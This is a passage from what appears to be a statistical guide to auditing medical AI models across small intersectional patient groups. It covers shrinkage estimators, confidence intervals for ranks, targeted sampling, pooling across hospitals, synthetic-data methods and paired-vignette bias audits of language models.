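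To find failures that nobody suspected, the auditor can split the data into two parts. The auditor searches the first part, using any method and any number of groups, then tests the few most worrying groups on the second part and corrects for multiple testing only across those few. Cherian and Candès suggest the same split for searches over unlimited numbers of groups, for example with a decision tree that finds the candidates. Suppose one candidate group has 20 positives in the second part. If the model's true sensitivity in that group were 0.50, an exact test at the 5% level would confirm the failure about 87% of the time. The test would wrongly confirm a failure in a sound model about 3% of the time.

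The two parts must not share any patients. Adu Bonsu's data suggest that the ranking of groups can change greatly from one part to another. The rankings in two parts had a correlation of only 0.03, though this was partly because they used different scores.

Splitting the data works poorly for the smallest groups, because a group with five deaths is left with only two or three in each half. Auditors should confirm findings in these groups on new patients, from later months or other hospitals.

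Finally, the auditor can use a third verdict, "cannot tell", much like Ferrara's "no-power zone". The two presumptions of Himmelreich and colleagues can be used to assign it. Suppose again that the minimum sensitivity is 0.70. The optimist presumes that the model meets this minimum for a group, and the pessimist presumes that it doesn't. The group fails if its data overturn the optimist's presumption, meets the standard if they overturn the pessimist's, and gets "cannot tell" if they overturn neither.

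In the intensive care audit, the model flagged 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare. If its true sensitivity were exactly 0.70, it would do at least this well only 1.4% of the time, so this group meets the standard if the auditor tests it alone. For Black women with "Other" insurance, the verdict is "cannot tell" because the data could overturn neither presumption. This group had only five deaths, too few to clear it whatever the result. Even when a model flags every death, the auditor needs at least nine deaths to rule out a sensitivity below 0.70, and more than half the groups in that audit had fewer.

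An auditor who wants to approve the model as a whole has to show that it performs acceptably in every group. This requires no correction for multiple testing, because each additional group makes wrongful approval harder. However, every group must include enough positive cases, and few hospitals have that many.

A vendor who prefers not to look for a problem could use "cannot tell" as an excuse. That is harder if the auditor also reports how many positives would be enough to tell. A single prespecified test needs about 35 positives to have an 80% chance of detecting a sensitivity of 0.60 where other patients have 0.80, so a group with five positives needs about 30 more.

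## Better estimates for small groups and the certainty of their ranks

Until more patients arrive, the auditor still has to report a figure for a group with five positives, and the group's raw result is a poor estimate. Shrinkage usually gives a better one by moving each group's measured result toward a common value. Most versions move small groups further than large ones, so small groups reach the ends of a ranking by chance less often, which also reduces the winner's curse.

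### Empirical Bayes

The simplest version that takes group size into account is empirical Bayes. It treats the true results of the groups as draws from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. For a group with measured result y and standard error s,

estimate = m + w(y − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The weight w is the share of the group's distance from the mean that remains after shrinkage. It is close to 1 when the group has plenty of data and close to 0 when it has very little.

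Suppose the mean sensitivity is 0.80 and the true group values have a standard deviation of 0.05:

| | Group with 5 positives | Group with 100 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Squared standard error | 0.16/5 = 0.032 | 0.16/100 = 0.0016 |
| Weight on the group's own result | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Estimate | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 95% interval | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

The small group looked far worse before shrinkage, but afterwards the large group has the lower estimate. The standard errors use the mean sensitivity of 0.80 because five patients are too few to give a reliable standard error. With these numbers, the weight simplifies to n/(n + 64), where n is the number of positives. The auditor's assumption about groups in general therefore counts as much as 64 extra patients with an average result, so five real patients move the estimate only slightly away from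 the mean.

The new order isn't certain either. The intervals overlap heavily, and the probability that the larger group really has the lower sensitivity is about 71%.

The method is "empirical" because the auditor estimates m and τ from the audit itself. The corrected variance described earlier gives τ². If it is zero, every group gets the same estimate, so the groups can't be ranked. The value of τ can also change the ranking. In the example, the small group would stay at the bottom if τ were above about 0.09. A dozen groups are too few to estimate τ precisely, so repeating the calculation with several values is worthwhile.

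An older method, the James–Stein estimator, moves every group by the same fraction of its distance from the common value. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) point out in *SureMap* that this ignores group size, although a group with more data should move less. Using the same fraction for every group also means that James–Stein can never change their order. Its appeal is a 1961 theorem that, under standard assumptions and with three or more groups, the shrunken estimates have a lower total squared error on average than the raw results, whatever the true values are. The estimate for one unusual group can still get worse.

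These methods all assume that the groups resemble one another. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) state this assumption openly for schools and hospitals in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, where they expect institutions to be broadly similar after suitable adjustments. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites a study of identical late-stage drug trials, which suggests that shrunken subgroup results can be better predictions than ordinary ones.

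### Structured regression

Empirical Bayes moves Hispanic women over 80 toward the average of all patients. Other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80 are probably a better guide. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a regression to borrow from these related groups. It works like this:

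1. The auditor measures the result in each cell and estimates its variance. Small cells give unreliable variances, so the method assumes that individual results vary equally in every cell, estimates that variance from all the data and divides it by the cell's size.
2. The auditor describes each cell with yes-or-no indicators. With four categories of race and ethnicity, four age bands and two genders there are 32 cells and 42 indicators: one for each cell, four for race and ethnicity, four for age and two for gender. Hispanic women over 80 have a "yes" on four of them. The auditor can also add clinical averages, such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year.
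3. A weighted lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients, predicts the cells' results from these indicators. It minimises

 sum of (prediction − measured result)²/variance + λ × sum of the absolute coefficients.

Dividing by the variance gives large cells more influence. The lasso penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so a cell keeps its own adjustment only if its result differs enough from what its race, age and gender predict. The auditor chooses the penalty's strength, λ, by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression on nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth. A λ of zero returns the raw results, while a very large λ gives every cell the same weighted average. Lasso estimates are deliberately biased, which makes ordinary bootstrap intervals too narrow, so Herlihy and colleagues bootstrap a second regression that penalises only the indicators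 the lasso dropped.

A variant of the regression can test whether a disparity is more than additive. The auditor fits two ordinary regressions without a penalty, one with indicators for race and gender only and one that also has indicators for their combinations. If the second fits better than chance would explain, the race and gender gaps don't just add up, and the estimates show whether the combined group does worse or better than the sum of the two gaps.

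Like the tests for single groups, this one assumes independent records. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to speech recognition, using 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, race and gender seemed to interact strongly, with p-values below 0.001. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the evidence supported separate gaps by race and by gender, but not an interaction.

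They also ran the test on artificial data with known answers. The test detected the interaction between age and race where they had planted one, but it also detected one in data where the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, perhaps because the regression used averages from small samples of patients. An apparent intersectional effect may therefore be a clinical difference that the auditor measured badly.

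### The diabetes experiment

Testing the accuracy of these estimates requires knowing the true values. Herlihy and colleagues approximated them using a large dataset of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They trained a model on a quarter of the records to predict readmission within 30 days, and assumed that a hospital would offer extra care to the 20% of patients with the highest scores. They treated the values calculated from the other 73,988 admissions as the true ones. They then drew samples of 5,000 from these admissions, the size of a realistic audit, and checked how close each method's estimates came to the true values.

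The 5,000 records are spread very unevenly across 32 cells. In one sample, 2,689 records were of women and 620 were of women over 80, but only six were of Hispanic women over 80. Eight cells had fewer than ten records and nearly half had fewer than 25.

Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all gave substantially more accurate estimates than the raw results, on average over 20 samples and six performance measures, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in small groups and empirical Bayes slightly better in large ones, but the three methods performed similarly, so a hospital without a statistician would lose little accuracy by using the simple formula.

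Structured regression improved the estimates for tiny groups much more than it narrowed their intervals. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but they were at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones.

The experiment was inconclusive for missed cases, a measure that counts only readmitted patients. The intervals were wide and mostly overlapped, even after shrinkage, and no test detected variation between groups (p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.74). Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the sample was too small and warn against reading the result as equal performance. They did find differences between groups in false positives, accuracy and the share of patients selected for extra care, and the clinical features could not explain these differences.

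### Using the scores instead of the errors

Sensitivity discards information because it counts an ill patient scored just below the threshold as a miss, the same as one scored near zero. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use the scores themselves. They fit a second statistical model, called an evaluation model, of how the medical model's scores are distributed among ill and healthy patients, given their group and other characteristics. They then simulate many scores from the evaluation model and calculate the AUROC, false positive rate or any similar measure from the simulated patients. The same evaluation model can be used for all the measures, whereas structured regression needs a new fit for each.

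The first test used five million simulated people whose characteristics were modelled on a US health survey. The task was to predict a cardiovascular risk score. In samples of 10,000, at least one evaluation model beat the raw results in each of six scenarios, with the largest gains in small groups. Results on real readmission data were similar.

But when the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, an evaluation model that only added up separate effects estimated the AUROC much less accurately than the raw results did, even in some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues therefore check, for every group, whether the evaluation model predicts held-out patients better than a smooth curve fitted to that group's scores alone. If the curve predicts better, the auditor changes the evaluation model or goes back to the raw result. In their simulation, this check showed that the additive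 model was unsuitable.

Herlihy and colleagues, however, found that model-based metrics were clearly less accurate than the other shrinkage methods in the diabetes experiment, and that their narrow intervals missed the true value too often. This may be partly because the version they tested had no indicators for individual cells.

### SureMap

SureMap, by Khodak and colleagues, splits each cell's result into parts: a level shared by all cells, an effect for each attribute value, an effect for each combination and a remainder specific to that cell. Each kind of effect has its own standard deviation, so if age matters and sex doesn't, the method lets age effects vary and shrinks sex effects toward zero. With three attributes there are only eight standard deviations, which SureMap chooses using Stein's unbiased risk estimate. This formula estimates the method's error from the same data, so the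 auditor doesn't have to set aside any patients' data.

On a diabetes dataset with about 100,000 records, SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression and a James–Stein method, again mostly in small groups. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as the James–Stein method. Most of the benefit came from the shared level and the single-attribute effects. In a test on US census data, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

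SureMap can also use results from other organisations that bought the same model. They need to share only each group's average and count and an overall variance, not patient records. In the census test, which treated 50 states and territories as the customers, this typically halved the error of the raw results but made the estimates worse for two of the 50.

### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists developed a similar method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), to study differences in health. An auditor can apply it to patients who have the condition, modelling whether the AI flagged each one.

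The analysis has two steps. The first regression includes only a random effect for each cell, which shrinks small cells toward the average. It yields the share of all variation that lies between cells:

share between cells = V/(V + 3.29).

V is the variance between cells on the log-odds scale, and 3.29 is the standard value for the variance between individuals on that scale. In the example with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, V is about 0.10 and the share is 3%. Knowing a patient's cell would therefore help very little in predicting whether the model will miss that patient.

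The second regression adds race, gender and the other attributes as separate effects. If V falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the sum of these effects accounts for 80% of the variation between cells. The remaining 20% is departure from this additive pattern, and each cell's random effect estimates that cell's departure.

MAIHDA can describe the overall pattern and also test whether a broad category conceals differences. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) applied it to students of introductory physics. Of 19 Asian subgroups, 11 had a probability above 95% of differing from the combined Asian category on a test at the start of the course, and 15 did on the test at the end. The combined category came from earlier years than the subgroups, so some of the difference may be due to changes over time. The paper doesn't rank the subgroups, to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

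As with the corrected variance, though, a small share between cells is no proof that every cell is safe.

### The failure that shrinkage hides

The main objection to all these methods is that they can hide very poor performance in a small group. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 0.40 in the group with five positives. In a typical sample, the model flags two of the five patients, and the empirical Bayes estimate is 0.77. Even if the model missed all five, the estimate would be 0.74, the same as for the group of 100 measured at 0.70. About 93% of the weight in the small group's estimate comes from the assumed average, which contains no information specific to these patients.

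Khodak and colleagues concede that SureMap's estimates are biased toward less disparity and can make a model look fairer than it is. The success of shrinkage in experiments doesn't answer this objection, because the experiments mostly measure average error over groups. A method can have a very low average error and still estimate poorly for the one group that the audit was meant to find.

The danger is greatest when the group is small, most other groups are alike (so τ is small), and the group's problem is specific to it. Borrowing from related groups helps with a failure that affects, for example, all older patients, because the related groups show the same pattern, but it hides a failure that arises only in combination. In the earlier invented example, a model misses 35% of Black women with a condition, while adding the race and sex gaps predicts 23%. If cells usually depart from the additive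 prediction by about 3 percentage points, a shrunken estimate would be 24% when based on 10 Black women with the condition and 31% when based on 400. With only 10, the estimate in effect rests on the assumption Crenshaw objected to, that Black women's disadvantage is the sum of the disadvantages associated with race and sex.

The simple formula assumes that a group's true result is unrelated to how precisely the auditor can measure it. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) state this assumption for their own method in *A Discrimination Report Card* and note that it may not hold unless the data are transformed. There is good reason to doubt it in medical AI, because groups that are small in the audit data were often small in the training data too, and the model may perform worse for them as a result. Shrinking their results toward an average dominated by large groups would then systematically overstate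 how well the model works for them.

Several checks help:

- Publish the raw counts next to every shrunken estimate. "0.77, from 2 of 5" tells the reader how little the group itself contributed.
- Plot the raw results against group size. If small groups do worse on average, and not just more variably, the common value should depend on size.
- Calculate how surprising the raw result would be if the assumptions were right. Suppose the model flagged 8 of 20 positives in a group. Empirical Bayes would estimate the sensitivity at 0.70, but a true spread of 0.05 around 0.80 would produce a result this poor less than once in 1,000 times. The group probably doesn't belong with the others, and the auditor should investigate it instead of relying on the estimate.
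- Compare the method with a group's own data on held-out patients, as Miller and colleagues do.

The third check gives a probability of 6 or 7% for two flagged out of five, so that result is not very surprising. Much like the exact test for a single group, the check catches a hidden failure in a group of 20 but will often miss one in a group of five.

Some newer methods use the data to set how much a group's estimate borrows from other groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) adapts one from clinical trials, where researchers use it to decide how far to rely on data from past patients. The paper applies it to school tests, where the main US assessment publishes no average for a group with fewer than 62 students. Dynamic borrowing should hide fewer failures when a group clearly differs from the rest, but the difference has to show in the group's own data, which is rare with only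 five patients.

Shrunken estimates are therefore a good basis for deciding where to look first, and a bad basis for declaring a small group safe.

### What the league tables taught

Even good estimates can produce an unreliable ranking. British statisticians argued about this in the 1990s, when the government began publishing examination results and hospital indicators. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe how the media immediately turned each publication into a ranking and scrutinised the apparent best and worst. Officials hoped to make the comparisons fair by adjusting for pupils' earlier attainment or for how ill patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter agreed that adjustment was an improvement, but argued that adjusted tables have many of the same defects as raw ones. They also warned that "no amount of fancy statistical footwork" makes up for unsuitable or unreliable data.

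One response was to stop ranking. *Performance league tables*, an article on the National Health Service, instead recommends control charts, which show the units that fall outside the range random variation would produce. The bootstrap band in FairLens does much the same for groups of patients.

Another response was to calculate ranks that allow for chance. Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, used the pregnancy rates of 13 Dutch fertility clinics to calculate each clinic's expected rank. The expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of 1 to 13, and some clinics were almost level. They also calculated "rankability", the share of the variation between clinics that reflects true differences. If all groups in an audit have the same number of positives, rankability equals the weight w in the shrinkage formula. In the example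 above, it would be 61% with 100 positives per group but only 7% with five, so a ranking of 30 cells with five deaths each would be almost entirely noise.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank can have a confidence interval, just as a sensitivity can. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, explain how to construct one, using five US areas ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life. The area of Trenton came third. To find out how secure that place was, they compared Trenton with each of the other four areas, using intervals wide enough to be right about all four differences at once. One area, Linton, was clearly better and another, Albany, was clearly worse. The other two were too close to call. Trenton's true rank could therefore be second, third or fourth. In general, the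 interval runs from

(number clearly better) + 1 to (number of groups) − (number clearly worse).

The same comparisons give a list of candidates for the top or bottom places. Four of the five areas could have been among the best two.

Mogstad and colleagues show that simple bootstrap intervals for ranks are unreliable when several groups have equal or nearly equal true values. These intervals come from resampling the patients, ranking the groups in each new sample and taking the middle 95% of each group's ranks. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter suggested resampling of this kind, and the PISA international school tests have reported ranges of ranks based on it. As the number of tied groups grows, the chance that the interval contains the true rank falls toward zero. This matters especially in an audit, because a model that works equally well for everyone produces such ties.

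Valid confidence intervals for ranks can be wide. Mogstad and colleagues found fairly narrow ones for the 50 most populous areas of the United States, but the rankings became much less informative when they included all areas or moved to counties and neighbourhoods. Audits lose information in the same way when they move from marginal groups to cells. The free software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) calculates these intervals. The general method relies on large samples, so the interval for a group with five positives is only a rough guide.

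### The probability of being the worst

A hospital usually wants to know only which group the model serves worst. Bayesian methods can estimate the probability that each group is the worst served. A computer draws a plausible sensitivity for every group, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often each group has the lowest.

Here are the four invented groups from the discussion of significant excess, with rank 1 as the worst. The flat prior is the one from size-adaptive testing, and the shrinkage prior again has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

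| Group | Flagged | Possible ranks | Probability of being worst, flat prior | Probability of being worst, shrinkage prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 1 to 4 | 77% | 5% |
| B | 60 of 100 | 1 to 3 | 13% | 90% |
| C | 13 of 20 | 1 to 4 | 10% | 5% |
| D | 760 of 1,000 | 2 to 4 | under 1% | under 1% |

The rank intervals exclude very little. Only the difference between B and D is clear, so A could rank anywhere from worst to best. The probabilities are more decisive, but they depend almost completely on the prior. Someone who thinks a sensitivity of 0.30 is as likely as 0.80 will conclude that A is probably the worst group, while someone who believes that groups rarely differ by more than 10 points will be fairly sure that the worst is B. Group A has only five patients, too few to show which of them is right about it. An auditor who publishes such a probability should publish the prior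 with it, and preferably the probability under a second prior too.

### Grades instead of places

Kline and colleagues offer a compromise between a full ranking and no ranking. They sent large US employers about 84,000 fictitious job applications under distinctively Black or white names, then graded 97 of the firms by the racial gap in how often they contacted applicants.

Their method treats each pair of firms as a bet. Putting the pair in the right order earns λ points, the wrong order costs one point and declaring a tie costs nothing. It pays to order the pair only if the probability of being right is above

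1/(1 + λ).

With λ set at 0.25, a mistake loses four times as many points as a correct answer gains, so a decision needs an 80% probability of being correct. Decisions about different pairs of firms can conflict. For example, the first firm may be clearly worse than the third, while the second can't be told apart from either. To resolve such conflicts, a computer searches for the consistent set of grades with the most points overall.

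With these rules, the 97 firms received only three grades. Firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants about 24% more often than Black applicants, compared with 3% for the best grade. The expected share of pairs in the wrong order was 3.9%. Keeping this share low meant losing detail, and the grades had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true ranking. Adding each firm's industry raised the correlation to 0.46 and produced four grades, with an expected 5.6% of pairs in the wrong order. Using information from related units helped here because firms in the same industry behaved similarly.

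In the first example in this section, the group with 100 positives had a 71% probability of being worse than the group with five. That is below 80%, so the two would share a grade, and the published grades would not show the reversal of their ranks. Among the four groups in the table, under the shrinkage prior, B would get the worse grade and A, C and D would share the better one. A and D would then look equally good, although one grade is based on 1,000 patients and the other on five, so each grade needs the number of positives beside it.

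## Getting more evidence about small groups

Five patients are too few to provide strong evidence about their group, however the data are analyzed. When the existing data cannot show whether a model fails a group, the auditor needs more patients from that group or a different kind of test.

### Sampling more patients from rare groups

Sometimes the hospital already has the patients, but nobody has confirmed which of them had the condition, and doing so is slow. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that reading a single discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians.

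An auditor with a limited budget can take more of these records from rare groups. Suppose the budget is enough to find 1,000 positives. Suppose also that the model's true sensitivity is 0.60 for a group with 2% of the hospital's positives and 0.80 for everyone else.

| | Random sample | Targeted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Positives from the group | 20 | 200 |
| Positives from everyone else | 980 | 800 |
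| Standard error for the group | 0.110 | 0.035 |
| Standard error for everyone else | 0.013 | 0.014 |

The group's estimate becomes much more precise, while the other estimate loses almost no precision. But the overall result needs reweighting, because the group has ten times its natural share of the sample. A simple average over the targeted sample gives a sensitivity of 0.76. The correct figure is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.796. In general, each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of selecting that patient. Results for broader groups need weights too. If the auditor oversampled Asian women on Medicaid, an unweighted result for all women would count them too heavily.

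Weights matter even more when selection depends on the model's output. Suppose the model flags 100 of a group's 1,000 patients. Reviewers check all 100 and find 40 ill, then check a random 180 of the 900 unflagged patients and find four ill. Without weights, sensitivity would be 40/44, or 91%. But each unflagged patient in the sample represents five, so the model missed about 20 ill patients, and sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%. The uncertainty is large (roughly 45% to 88%) because the estimate of missed patients depends on only four cases.

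All this assumes that patients are selected at random with known probabilities. If staff confirmed the outcome only in patients a doctor was worried about, the auditor has to estimate the selection probabilities, and a bad estimate will bias the audit's results.

### Planning sample size group by group

To measure a sensitivity p to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

positives = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h².

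With an expected sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 62 positives in each group. Dividing by the disease frequency gives the number of patients needed from the group, and dividing again by the group's share gives the number the hospital must see if it doesn't target anyone:

| Group's share of patients | Disease frequency | Patients needed from the group | Patients of all groups | Time at 20,000 patients a year |
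|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 620 | 6,200 | 4 months |
| 2% | 10% | 620 | 31,000 | 19 months |
| 0.5% | 4% | 1,550 | 310,000 | 15.5 years |

Targeted review helps with the first two groups. For the third, even reviewing every patient would take too long at one hospital.

The margin should depend on the decision. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, develop this idea for researchers who are building a model. Their method predicts how uncertain each person's estimated risk will be:

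1. The researchers choose the main predictors, and can add attributes such as ethnicity to check fairness.
2. They describe how often each combination of predictor values occurs, using existing data or a summary from someone who holds the data.
3. They write down a provisional risk formula, perhaps from an earlier model.
4. Software calculates I, the average information that one patient contributes about the formula's coefficients.
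5. For a person with predictor values x and a study of n patients, the variance of the predicted risk, on the log-odds scale, is x I⁻¹ xᵀ/n.

People with rare combinations of values tend to have a larger variance, so they need a larger study.

In one example, a model predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three risk factors. The minimum sample size is 453 patients under an existing rule based on the patient population as a whole. About 2% of patients have all three risk factors and a true risk of 49%. With 453 patients, the interval for their risk would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. But if doctors give preventive treatment above a risk of 6%, they would treat this group at either 28% or 70%, and Riley and colleagues judge 453 patients sufficient. With a treatment threshold of 20%, Riley and colleagues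 suggest about 1,224.

An auditor can reason in the same way. A wide interval is acceptable if all of it lies above the hospital's minimum sensitivity.

Their second example predicts kidney injury in intensive care, where about 2% of patients were Asian. With 795 patients and ethnicity among the predictors, the average interval was 35 points wide for Asian patients and 13 for white patients. It was 17 points for both groups in a version planned for 511 patients that left out ethnicity. The second calculation assumes that one formula is right for every ethnic group, so the equal widths don't show that this version is fairer. If the formula is wrong for Asian patients, their interval will be narrower but around the wrong risk.

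### Pooling years and hospitals

Pooling data from several years assumes that the model, the patients and the records stayed much the same. For example, US hospitals switched to a new edition of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so the outcome may be defined differently before and after that date. The auditor can plot the result for all patients by year, and a sudden jump is a reason not to pool. A stable overall result is reassuring, but the small group's result may still have changed.

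Differences between hospitals can create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose a model works better at hospital A than at hospital B, but equally well for both groups within each:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, flagged | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Everyone else, flagged | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

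The pooled gap is 18 points because most of the small group goes to hospital B. The combined chest X-ray data from Boston and Stanford had the same weakness. Pooling can also hide a real gap if the group mostly goes to the hospital where the model works best.

An audit can correct for this by calculating the gap within each hospital and then averaging the gaps, giving more weight to hospitals with more positives from the group. This average is useful only if the gaps are similar, and it cannot include a hospital where nearly all patients belong to one group. The model does miss a larger share of the small group across all hospitals, as the pooled result shows, but the fault to repair is at hospital B.

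Even for patients as a whole, a model's accuracy elsewhere can be very different from its accuracy locally. In one experiment in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained models on data from US prostate cancer patients to predict death. Accuracy differed between US test patients and British patients by 17 to 35 percentage points, depending on the type of model, even though half the patients in each dataset had died.

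### Sharing counts instead of records

Hospitals that cannot exchange patient records can still pool some results. To calculate a group's sensitivity, each hospital needs to send only the number of patients in the group who have the condition and how many of them the model flagged. Adding these counts across hospitals gives the same sensitivity as pooling the records. AUROC requires more detail, such as counts of ill and healthy patients in each band of scores. SureMap, described earlier, also needs only summaries.

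Counts hide differences in how hospitals define groups, such as whom each one records as "Other". The hospitals must also agree on the groups in advance, because they can't form new ones from the totals. And data owners often withhold counts below about ten to protect privacy, which removes the groups that need pooling.

A hospital can instead add random noise to every count. Differential privacy, the standard method, limits how much any one patient can affect what the hospital releases. At a common setting, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, whatever the size of the group. That hardly matters if the model missed 300 of 1,000 patients, but if it missed three of five, the published count of misses could easily be one or five.

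Hospitals can also release artificial records that imitate the real ones. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) found that fairness measures on such data differed from those on the real data by less than 0.1 on average. That is encouraging for a rough check, but many audits try to detect gaps of about 0.1, and the average can hide larger errors in the smallest groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors can be larger for these groups because the generator has fewer records to learn from, the privacy noise is larger relative to the group, and the group's medical patterns may be too complex for the generator to represent.

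### Using records without a confirmed outcome

Hospitals usually have far more patients with a model score than patients with a confirmed outcome. Gao and Gronsbell's method, Infairness, uses both. Within each group, it fits a regression to the confirmed records to predict the probability of disease from the model's score and other facts such as age and insurance. It then applies the regression to the unconfirmed records and calculates

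sensitivity = total probability among flagged patients / total probability among all patients.

Suppose a group has 100 flagged patients with an average probability of illness of 0.60 and 900 unflagged patients with an average of 0.05. The expected numbers of ill patients are 60 and 45, so the estimated sensitivity is 60/105, or 57%.

Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from discharge summaries, using 872 confirmed and 28,766 unconfirmed records. Adding the unconfirmed records reduced the variance of the estimated gap between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%. That makes the interval about a quarter narrower, though it still included zero.

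A worse method can hide a disparity. Gao and Gronsbell also tested beta calibration, which makes stronger assumptions about how scores relate to disease. In a simulation where the quality of the scores varied between groups, it substantially underestimated the gap in sensitivity. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap in about 70% of runs with 400 confirmed records, but in fewer than 40% with 1,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around an inaccurate estimate.

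Infairness avoids this by fitting each group separately, so every group needs its own confirmed records. Its intervals were already less reliable when the smallest group had about 40 such records, and the published version compares only two groups. An auditor could instead fit one regression to all groups, but that would assume a given score means the same in every group, which is one of the things the audit is supposed to test.

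*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) estimates performance using the scores of several models for the same task. The method looks for clusters of patients with similar scores and uses a few confirmed records to work out which cluster contains the ill patients. With 20 to 100 confirmed records and 1,000 unconfirmed ones, the error in estimated performance was about a fifth of that from the confirmed records alone. These results are mainly for whole populations. In a small group, if every model gives low scores to the same ill patients, the method will probably count those patients as healthy and miss the models' failure.

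### Testing on synthetic patients

The 3S method of van Breugel and colleagues tests a model on artificial patients. The auditor trains a generator, a program that learns to imitate data, on the whole test set. The auditor then uses it to produce as many patients as needed from a chosen group and measures the model's performance on them. The generator is meant to learn general relationships, such as how age and symptoms relate to disease, from all the patients in the test set and apply them to the small group.

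They tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets, treating results on a large set of held-out real records as the truth. For intersectional groups, the average error was 11.9 percentage points with 3S and 20.3 with the real test records. This comparison included only groups with at least 100 records, and sampling error in the accuracy of a group that large should average no more than about 4 points. Something else must have contributed to the 20.3-point error, so the advantage of 3S may not carry over to other audits.

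3S can also make an estimate much worse. In a comparison of generators, the best one estimated accuracy to within 3 points for four racial groups but was wrong by 17.6 points for the fifth, which made up 9% of the data. The test set would have contained about 190 real people from that group, enough to measure accuracy directly with a standard error below 4 points. The generator's error hardly varied between runs, so rerunning it would not have exposed the problem.

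A generator can create a false disparity by copying the peculiarities of a few real patients. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that this kind of overfitting is more common for underrepresented groups. A generator can also hide a real disparity. If women with a disease have different symptoms from men and the data contain few such women, the generator may produce women with men's symptoms, whom the model being audited then diagnoses correctly.

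The number of synthetic patients doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. If the model flagged two of five real positives and the generator makes 5,000 more like them, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.007, but the information still comes from five people and the generator's assumptions. 3S therefore trains several generators and reports how much their estimates differ. With fewer than ten real records in a group, its intervals spanned 0.1 to 0.2, and van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data. Even those intervals may be too narrow, because all the generators are trained on data from the same few people.

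### Paired cases for language models

An auditor can test how a language model handles written cases about a group without having any patients from that group. In a paired-vignette audit, the auditor copies a case description, changes only the patient's demographic label and compares the model's recommendations. A hospital that has treated only three Asian women on Medicaid can still test the model on 1,000 cases with that label.

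Omar and colleagues published an audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Patients with LGBTQIA+ labels were reportedly referred for mental health care at six to seven times the rate for other groups. High-income patients received more recommendations for advanced imaging. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

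The direction of a shift can depend on the model and the task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but estimated that women needed less pain medication.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, studied emergency triage in October 2026. They took 120 real cases from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV and wrote each in five versions: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and no race. "A 47-year-old male presents" became "A 47-year-old Black male presents", and everything else stayed identical. Five open-weight models assigned an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. This is how often the level differed between the Black and White versions, out of 1,440 comparisons per model:

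| Model | Level differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

If the label had no effect, randomness in the models' answers would still change some levels, but about equally often in each direction. The evidence for an effect is therefore the imbalance between the counts in each direction, not the percentages. The counts come from only 120 cases, each compared 12 times, so an auditor who calculates a confidence interval should resample whole cases.

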